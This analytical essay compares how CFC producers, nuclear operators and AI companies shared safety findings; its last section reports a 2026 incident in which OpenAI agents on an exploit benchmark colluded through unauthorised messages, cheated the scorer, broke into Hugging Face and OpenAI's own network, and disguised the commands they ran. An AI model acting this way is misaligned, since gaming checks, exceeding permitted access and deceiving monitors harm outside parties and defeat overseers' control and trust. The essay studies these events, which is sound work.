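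A dispute in the early 1990s supports the opposing view. By then most governments accepted the science, but they disagreed about how soon to give up HCFCs, which are substitutes for CFCs that do less damage to ozone. Falkner describes a near reversal of roles, in which most European governments wanted an early end to HCFCs and the Americans wanted more time. DuPont was expanding its production of HCFCs, while ICI was trying to move its customers straight to chemicals that contained no chlorine. Both sides had the same expert reports, so the reports can't explain why they disagreed.

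Public pressure is a weaker explanation than expert consensus or corporate profit, at least in the United States. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites a poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone loss ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, rejects any account that relies on expert consensus or corporate profit alone. That seems right for the rich countries. Expert consensus is a much weaker explanation for China and India, which joined after being offered money. Haas did his interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, so they are little evidence of how officials in Beijing or Delhi decided.

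### Russia misses the deadline

In 1992 the members of the Montreal Protocol brought forward the deadline for ending CFC production in richer countries to the start of 1996. Russia, whose economy was collapsing, had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations and factories. In 1995 it told the other members it would miss the deadline.

Russia admitted the problem, so nobody had to detect it. The members offered help but also tried to restrict Russian exports of CFCs. Barrett says an implicit threat to limit trade worked. Russia did stop, but only at the end of 2000, about five years late and after other countries had paid for it. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* reports that a World Bank initiative would compensate the producers, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund. UNEP's director said the closures would remove half of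 the world's remaining capacity to make CFCs and halons. The payments probably mattered at least as much as the threat, since Russia had been short of money from the beginning.

The members also closed a loophole. Countries could still trade in recycled CFCs, which are hard to tell from new ones. A later amendment, in a text published by the University of Oregon, bars a country that still produces a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it.

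### Finding hidden CFC-11 in the air

The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to end CFC production by 2010. It relies on governments to report their own output, and by then they reported almost no production of CFC-11, which had been widely used to make insulating foam.

Measurements of the atmosphere provide a separate check. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. In round numbers, if the air holds 5 million tonnes, it should lose 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 45,000, emissions must have replaced the other 55,000. Some emissions were expected because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, but these leaks should shrink over time.

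In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in CFC-11 at remote stations around the world had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Changes in air circulation could have caused part of the slowdown, and the team's more detailed models suggested that the true rise might be as little as half that size. But the gas was becoming more concentrated in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, which pointed to a new source in the north. In Hawaii, CFC-11 arrived together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

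Remote stations are far from any factory, so they measure the global total well but are poorly placed to locate a source. Matthew Rigby and colleagues therefore used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where CFC-11 rises sharply when polluted air blows over, and used weather models to work out where that air had been. They reported in *Nature* in May 2019 that eastern China had released about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world had no station close enough.

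The amounts were too large to come from old foam, so someone was probably making new CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported in July 2018 that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants.

Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, roughly their level before the rise. A second *Nature* study that year, by Sunyoung Park and colleagues, used the Korean and Japanese stations and found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level, a decline that accounted for about 60% of the global fall. The drop came so soon after the exposure and the inspections that they very likely caused it, although the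 measurements cannot separate their effects.

Barrett had argued that a treaty able to punish countries for staying out could easily punish them for cheating. The CFC-11 case is harder than the one he had in mind, because the culprits were private firms in China, a member country, and trade limits were useless until someone found them. Other countries could find them without China's permission because the gas drifted across the sea to their instruments. They still took more than five years to notice and publish the rise in emissions, and by then the firms had put a lot of CFC-11 into foam that will leak for decades.

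## Reactor accident findings shared among competing operators, 1975–1989

Unlike illegal CFC-11, which other countries could detect in the air, a dangerous reactor flaw usually leaves no trace outside the plant until there is an accident, so operators elsewhere depend on being told about it. In the 1970s, people in both the United States and the Soviet Union knew of such flaws but did not pass this on, and other plants later had accidents involving the same problems.

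### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The water cooling the core grew hotter and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water.

The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held, but the level rose while the reactor was losing water. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed more water up into the tank. Operators had learned not to let the tank fill completely, because the steam in it cushions changes in pressure, so they cut back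 the emergency pumps. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the training was at fault. After about 20 minutes someone closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and there were no serious consequences.

Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, both investigated. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, sent an analysis of the misleading water level to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's safety advisers.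 According to the official inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), nobody passed any of these warnings on to the companies running the reactors.

On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. The valve leaked for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

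The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the plant's operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve open. Instead, the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. Very little radioactive iodine escaped from the plant, but the commission put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, or more if the owners could not repair the reactor.

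The operators probably weren't warned because nobody had the job of turning a harmless event at one plant into an instruction for all the others. Babcock & Wilcox had a commercial reason to keep quiet about a weakness in its product, but that can't fully explain the lack of a warning, since the NRC had no reactors to sell and didn't warn the operators either. The instruction would have been easy to follow, because operators needed only to leave the pumps running until they were sure the reactor had enough water.

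### How American operators began to inspect each other

The commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to following stricter government rules. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consisted mainly of their chief executives. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* describes Three Mile Island as the industry's "first significant wake-up call", although the Davis-Besse incident 18 months earlier could have served as one.

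INPO collects lessons from individual plants and sends them to the others without naming the source. By 2010 it was also inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from rival utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks at the plant, watching how staff worked and handled simulated emergencies. Inspectors could take good ideas home, which helped spread tacit knowledge that written reports leave out.

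INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5, which means problems serious enough to shut it down. It keeps the grades from the public, but once a year its president reads them out to all the chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others there. The companies' joint insurer can also see the grades, and it charges better plants lower premiums. As of 2010, no company had left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, or it could lose its coverage.

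In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees explains why companies that had kept to themselves before 1979 accepted all this. After Three Mile Island, they realised that another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every nuclear plant. However carefully a company ran its own plants, its future therefore depended on the worst operator in the country.

Shared losses give companies a financial reason to warn each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident costs the plant's owner 1,000 and each of 25 other companies 40, through stricter rules and lost public support. If one of those companies can reduce the chance of the accident by one percentage point by sending a warning, it saves itself 0.4 on average. That is more than a letter costs, so the company benefits from sending one even if it doesn't care about the plant's owner.

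With the same numbers, an improvement that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth 10 to the plant's owner and another 10 to the other 25 companies combined. If it costs 15, the owner will not pay for it voluntarily, although the industry as a whole would gain. The other companies therefore have good reason to put pressure on the owner, which is why they wanted inspections as well as letters.

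Rees, who based the book on more than a hundred interviews, credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed. From the 1980s to 2010, the number of automatic emergency shutdowns at American reactors each year fell sharply, and the industry's rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its earlier level.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Owners later had more to gain from avoiding shutdowns because reactors became more valuable, with sale prices rising almost tenfold in a year and a half around 2000. Every company belonged to INPO, so there were no American plants outside it for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has also questioned whether an organisation can impartially inspect the companies that pay for it.

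### The Leningrad accident and what Chernobyl was not told

Soviet operators had even less reason to compete, since they all worked for the same state. However, the Leningrad plant belonged to the secretive ministry that made nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry. Leningrad had the first RBMK-1000, a new type of large reactor that the Soviet Union also planned to build at Chernobyl and elsewhere.

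*The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the accident, mostly from memoirs. In the early hours of 30 November 1975, an operator who was meant to disconnect an idle generator disconnected the working one by mistake, and the reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, then built up in the core and made the reactor hard to restart. Under pressure to meet the plan for electricity output, the crew broke the operating rules and pulled out almost all the control rods, which also absorb neutrons, to restart it. Power rose quickly in one small part of the core while the rest stayed almost inactive. A fuel channel burst, and workers later had to remove nearly a hundred damaged fuel assemblies. The accident released a large amount of radioactivity, and nobody told the people living nearby.

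The weapons ministry investigated its own accident and refused to let energy ministry officials take part or read the findings, although the energy ministry was preparing to run the same kind of reactor. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the control room the next day and asked to see the log. The staff refused because the plant's director had forbidden them to share it with anyone from the energy ministry. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. Within two days of the accident, the government had approved two more RBMK reactors for Chernobyl.

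Some of the remedies did reach other plants. Yusov and colleagues report that the designers added control rods and changed the operating rules to require a minimum reserve equivalent to 15 rods in the core. But *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that the operators at Chernobyl thought the reserve was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. They did not realise that with too few rods inserted, the reactor could become unstable and the emergency shutdown might not work. The reserve was also awkward to check, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

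In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered another flaw. The control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed out water at the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so an emergency shutdown could at first increase the power there.

This time the chief designer told the other plants about the problem and promised to correct it. He proposed limiting how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but never imposed the limit. The IAEA advisers wrote that the matter was apparently forgotten. Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

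On 26 April 1986, the crew at Chernobyl were running a test at low power with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and a power surge destroyed the reactor. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group could not be certain what began the surge, but thought the descending rods were probably a decisive factor. It also faulted the crew for changing the test procedure on the spot and breaking the rule that required a minimum reserve of rods in the core. The crew might have been less willing to break that rule if they had understood the reason for it.

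Even after the Chernobyl accident, Soviet experts did not tell other countries what they knew about the flaw in the control rods. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the operators instead. Western analysts then suggested the flaw themselves, because the published explanation did not seem to account for so large a power surge. The Soviet experts acknowledged it the following year.

### A world association of operators

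Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that nearly all 150 organisations running nuclear plants, in 31 countries, had come to sign its charter. Its first chairman, the British electricity executive Lord Marshall, told them it was sad that "we have needed accidents to persuade us". WANO's *Our history* gives the same reason for its founding as Rees gave for INPO's, that after Chernobyl an event at one plant affected every plant.

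Its members agreed to exchange information faster, share a database and let staff at different plants contact each other directly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NUCLEAR EXPERTS UNITE TO PREVENT FUTURE ACCIDENTS* (1989). Borets would have been much more likely to learn about Leningrad under such an arrangement. Operators from the two blocs set this up five years before American and Russian weapons laboratories agreed to exchange information on warhead safety. This was probably in part because the operators could discuss a stuck valve without revealing how to build a weapon.

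No British energy official attended WANO's launch, and a minister told Parliament that the association was independent of government (Hansard, 1989). Independence may have made it easier for operators to speak openly, but it also meant that WANO had no regulator of its own to turn to if a member ignored its advice. WANO began slowly. An international team carried out the first peer inspection in 1992, at Paks in Hungary, and WANO published its first report on significant operating experience only in 1998.

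### Where the arrangement might not work

American utilities in 1979 mostly sold electricity in their own areas, so a company in Ohio did not gain customers when a reactor in Pennsylvania closed. Suppose instead that each of the 25 companies in the invented example gained 50 in new business from another company's accident and lost 40 to stricter rules and public hostility. It would be 10 better off, so a company that thought only of profit would keep its warning to itself.

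By around 2000, some American reactors belonged to companies that competed to sell power, and INPO still worked. Competition therefore does not necessarily end this kind of sharing once it is established, although it might have stopped companies from starting it. After an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, some people proposed a similar body for offshore drilling. The head of the offshore regulator warned that drilling companies might not want competitors' inspectors to see their technology, which varied much more than reactor designs did. Oil executives also wanted assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

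The Leningrad accident showed that a lack of competition was not enough either. Unlike the Soviet plants, the American utilities also had a strong regulator. From December 1984 INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and held more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. INPO harshly criticised the company's restart plan, and several senior executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but on its own it had not fixed the plant before the shutdown.

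Operators were also more willing to share advice than to pay for expensive equipment. After Three Mile Island, European regulators began to require filters to remove radioactivity from gas released in an emergency. Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* reports that the American industry considered the filters too expensive and that neither American nor Japanese regulators required them. The NRC's staff later estimated the cost at $15 million to $20 million per reactor. In 2011, three reactors at Fukushima in Japan released unfiltered gas, and the contamination forced about 100,000 people to leave their homes for years. Japan now requires the filters.

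## An AI company's misalignment incident and its competitors, 2025–2026

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results on 27 August. This was a small version of the peer inspections that American nuclear operators began only after Three Mile Island, and it took place before either company had reported a serious accident. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

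The exchange required little of either company. Any customer could already use the tested models, and both companies had released newer ones by the time the results were published, so neither had to hold back a product. Competitors could not have tested the model behind most of the problems in 2026, because OpenAI had never released it.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long computer tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI gave each agent an exercise from a set called ExploitGym and intended the agent to work alone and without internet access. Some exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted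 for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages and began working together to cheat the program that scored them. They also reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to learn how the scoring worked. They obtained a limited amount of private data there. Over the following week they broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. None of this could have raised their scores, because OpenAI's scoring program did not include the check they were trying to get around.

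The agents were misaligned in the ordinary sense. OpenAI wanted them to solve the exercises by the permitted method, but they tried to get a passing score by other methods. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone outside the test.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July, linked its own agents to the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. The disclosure was quick, but Hugging Face had already reported the attack, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its part secret for long.

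An OpenAI team had seen an earlier sign in late May, when an agent used an unauthorised message board and reached the internet. The managers handling a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant and let the tests resume. Regulators and engineers had made much the same mistake when they failed to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse, although at OpenAI the warning had to be passed on only within one company.

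### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

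The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent each other. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part because it might help the group. A few refused, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the attack "clearly unethical".

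Some agents also tampered with the record of their actions. In at least 96 transcripts, the agent appeared to run one command while running another. METR found only small trials of this technique, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scoring program and were not thinking about human readers. But careful forgeries would have been harder to spot, so METR could not rule out that it had missed some.

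OpenAI supplied all the evidence, so it might have been able to withhold the worst of it. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. They objected that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI then gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected more or less automatically, some of which overlapped with the first batch. METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. If OpenAI had removed many transcripts, many messages would have had no author among those agents. This is a good check, although OpenAI also supplied the messages.

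A more awkward weakness was that AI agents did most of the reading, because the transcripts were often millions of words long and three people could not read them all. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and nearly all the rest had run on the unreleased research model. METR noticed that its AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that the readers had misled it on purpose.

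METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR said the text points out every important removal. The investigators admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Cotra went further in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last.

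### What a competitor could learn from it

The METR report gave competitors only part of the information they would need to judge whether their own models might do the same thing. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the research model's training because they were commercially valuable. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, on the day of publication, that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

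OpenAI's report gives a general explanation. As a training run that contributed to the research model went on, agents cheated in more complex ways and communicated without permission more often. Training sometimes rewarded the cheating. OpenAI also thinks the agents had learned to cooperate in exercises that allowed it and then did so where it was forbidden. A competitor could look for the same problems in its own training, but without the details. The United States had faced a similar difficulty in explaining its more complex weapon locks.

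The report also gives competitors a reason to feel safe. OpenAI had run the tests without many of the protections it uses for customers. When it later added its usual instructions and software, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A company that already monitored its internal tests could conclude that OpenAI had been careless.

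Other companies had seen milder versions of the behaviour. The Decoder reported that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A competitor could therefore search its own records instead of relying on OpenAI's word, much as DuPont could ask its own scientist about the ozone measurements.

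The records were enough to confirm that agents cheat and sometimes break rules to do it, but not that a more capable group of agents would cause a catastrophe. The claim about catastrophe was the part of the warning that would justify slowing down. The investigators did not study whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

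On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, employees of several AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing this down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, because they thought no company or country could easily do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem.

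Of the 1,134 people who had signed by the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total later reached 1,386. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the opposite view. According to Semafor, he argued that superintelligence should not belong to a few institutions and was surprised by how much doom there was in the debate.

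The letter does not mention the attack on Hugging Face, and the idea behind the letter is older than the attack. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discussed Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated and verified pause. On 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible for the attack, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of the leading companies broadly agreed that outsiders should test their models. The incident may have persuaded some people to sign the letter, but it can't have been the origin of either proposal.

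On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Neither report had tested this forecast.

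Amodei also anticipated that competitors would blame OpenAI. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and admitted that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. He was arguing that all of them shared the danger, whereas the hypothetical rival thinks another company has simply trained its model badly.

Amodei's plan had three parts. Each company would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access like an employee's so that they could check its safety practices, its training and any promise to slow down. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whatever its competitors did, but he made no such promise about slowing down. He also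 wrote that pacing progress did not mean halting training.

Leaders of three rival companies responded to Amodei's essay the day it was published, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published it at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m., OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

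Nine hours is little time for a company to assess a new danger, and at least two of the three had not changed their minds that day. Altman had talked about the need to slow down in July, and a Google employee who signed the letter named Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported having the option. Musk had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, but he had stayed out of the industry's calls for a slowdown, so his reply surprised many observers. All three replies were also non-binding, so a company could agree with Amodei in public and change nothing.

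### What the companies did

The clearest evidence of a company slowing its work comes from OpenAI and predates Amodei's essay. Altman said in July that OpenAI had stopped training the model involved. By 26 August it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Some of that work was restarting under new controls, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It said this had caused significant cost and delay.

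However, OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into its own network, so it had to repair its systems before it could safely continue, even if its managers thought the wider danger was exaggerated. The pause shows that the incident was serious enough to interrupt OpenAI's work. But because OpenAI itself had the accident, the pause does not show that one company's warning stopped another.

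*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the launch of its next model, Astra, in early September to strengthen its safeguards. The delay was short, and an engineer was using GPT-6 Astra by October, according to *'Mixed feelings'* (AFP, 2026). By November OpenAI had a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 that month.

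These were large improvements. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, the best models had scored under 1% in March. In two reviews that November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported scores of 70% for the new Astra and 79% for Fable on the standard version of the test. OpenAI also reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October, twice the share in March. Amodei and the employees had worried about this automation of AI research.

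The companies may nevertheless have slowed down. They may have trained much of these models before September, and nobody outside the companies knows how much better the models would otherwise have been. Amodei had also warned that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan, so it is very hard to tell from new releases whether a company has slowed down. An embedded evaluator could compare a company's plans with what it did, which is why Amodei thought evaluators had to come first.

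None of the endorsements on 12 September came with an announcement that a competitor had stopped a training run. The most expensive decision OpenAI announced that day was not to sell shares to the public in 2026. Altman told Fortune that the company was waiting because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a listing can be a costly signal, but a company that has just lost control of its agents may also delay because it expects a poor price for its shares. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time.

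### The proposed wait between models

In November, Amodei (2026) turned his plan into proposals for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of their models and allow outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the principles a "speed limit" intended to stop AI from completely taking over its own development.

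The wait would matter more as AI made research faster. The table shows how many models a company could build in a year if it could start useful work on the next one only when the wait was over. The development times are invented.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

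Even if development took no time, a company could build at most about six models a year with the shorter wait or four with the longer one. In practice the limit would be looser, since its staff could keep working with the older model during the wait. A company might also split one large improvement into several small ones so that no single model counted as much stronger. Someone would have to define "much stronger" and check whether each model met the definition, which again requires access to unreleased models.

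Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic, and that OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. The three companies were now asking the government to restrain all of them, and a company can support that while continuing to race until the law passes.

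### The antitrust suit and the White House accord

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking American antitrust law. That law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less or hold back better products, because customers then pay more or get less. Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

Six days after his essay, paying chatbot customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The endorsements were a weak promise to slow down, but the customers could quote them. If the companies had then made a detailed private agreement, they could have trusted each other more,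 but the legal risk would probably have been greater.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption to let companies discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. A company can strengthen its monitoring, invite evaluators or stop its own training run without asking a competitor. It needs legal protection mainly to agree with competitors on a common limit to how fast they all go, which is the part of Amodei's plan that would solve the collective action problem. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

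The lawsuit also gives a reluctant company an excuse. It can say it would slow down if the law allowed, and nobody can easily tell whether it means it. The CFC producers shared toxicity tests while competing to sell the substitutes, which suggests that AI companies could at least exchange findings about misalignment without agreeing on when to release models.

The government offered companies a way to act together without a private agreement. On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" was the administration's term for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to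 set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

Meta, whose chief executive had spoken against a slowdown, and the chipmaker Nvidia both joined the accord, probably because it required less than a slowdown. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but the announced deadlines did not include any limit on how fast companies improve their models. The standards were due a month after the auditors, so an auditor might have to start work in January without a common standard to apply. As of early December, neither deadline had passed.

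### Why the competitors agreed

David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, accused the companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei answered critics with a long post defending Anthropic's approach to regulation and to talking about AI's risks. In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, people would know that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. He repeated the accusation of regulatory capture in response to the November proposals.

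Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported well-considered regulation for years, even when people accused it of this, and had tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit. The company's promise to accept evaluators before any law required them was a better answer than either statement, because it let outsiders see some of what the company did. But the promise only partly met the challenge, since Sacks had asked for a slower pace. OpenAI could point to a training run it had already paused.

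Commercial advantage could explain Amodei's proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. A leading company has less to fear from a slowdown that applies to everyone. Commercial advantage could also explain Altman's support, because OpenAI had already interrupted its own training and would lose less ground if others waited too. Musk might have hoped that SpaceXAI could catch up. But pacing could not both preserve Anthropic's lead and let Musk close it, so an explanation that fits all three men this easily is not very informative. Large companies might still agree on rules that smaller ones could not afford to follow, which is a more plausible version of Sacks's charge than a plan to help Anthropic alone.

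Fear of harsher regulation explains the timing better. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Members of Congress were urging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. The midterm elections were less than eight weeks away. Berkowitz suggested that the companies might have no other way to avoid rules they had not shaped. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suspected someone had orchestrated Coxon's resignation.

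The companies kept asking for limits after the elections, which is evidence that their requests were not just a campaign stunt. But they may still have been worried about Congress. The Democrats won both houses, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. A company that feared such laws had even more reason in December to propose its own.

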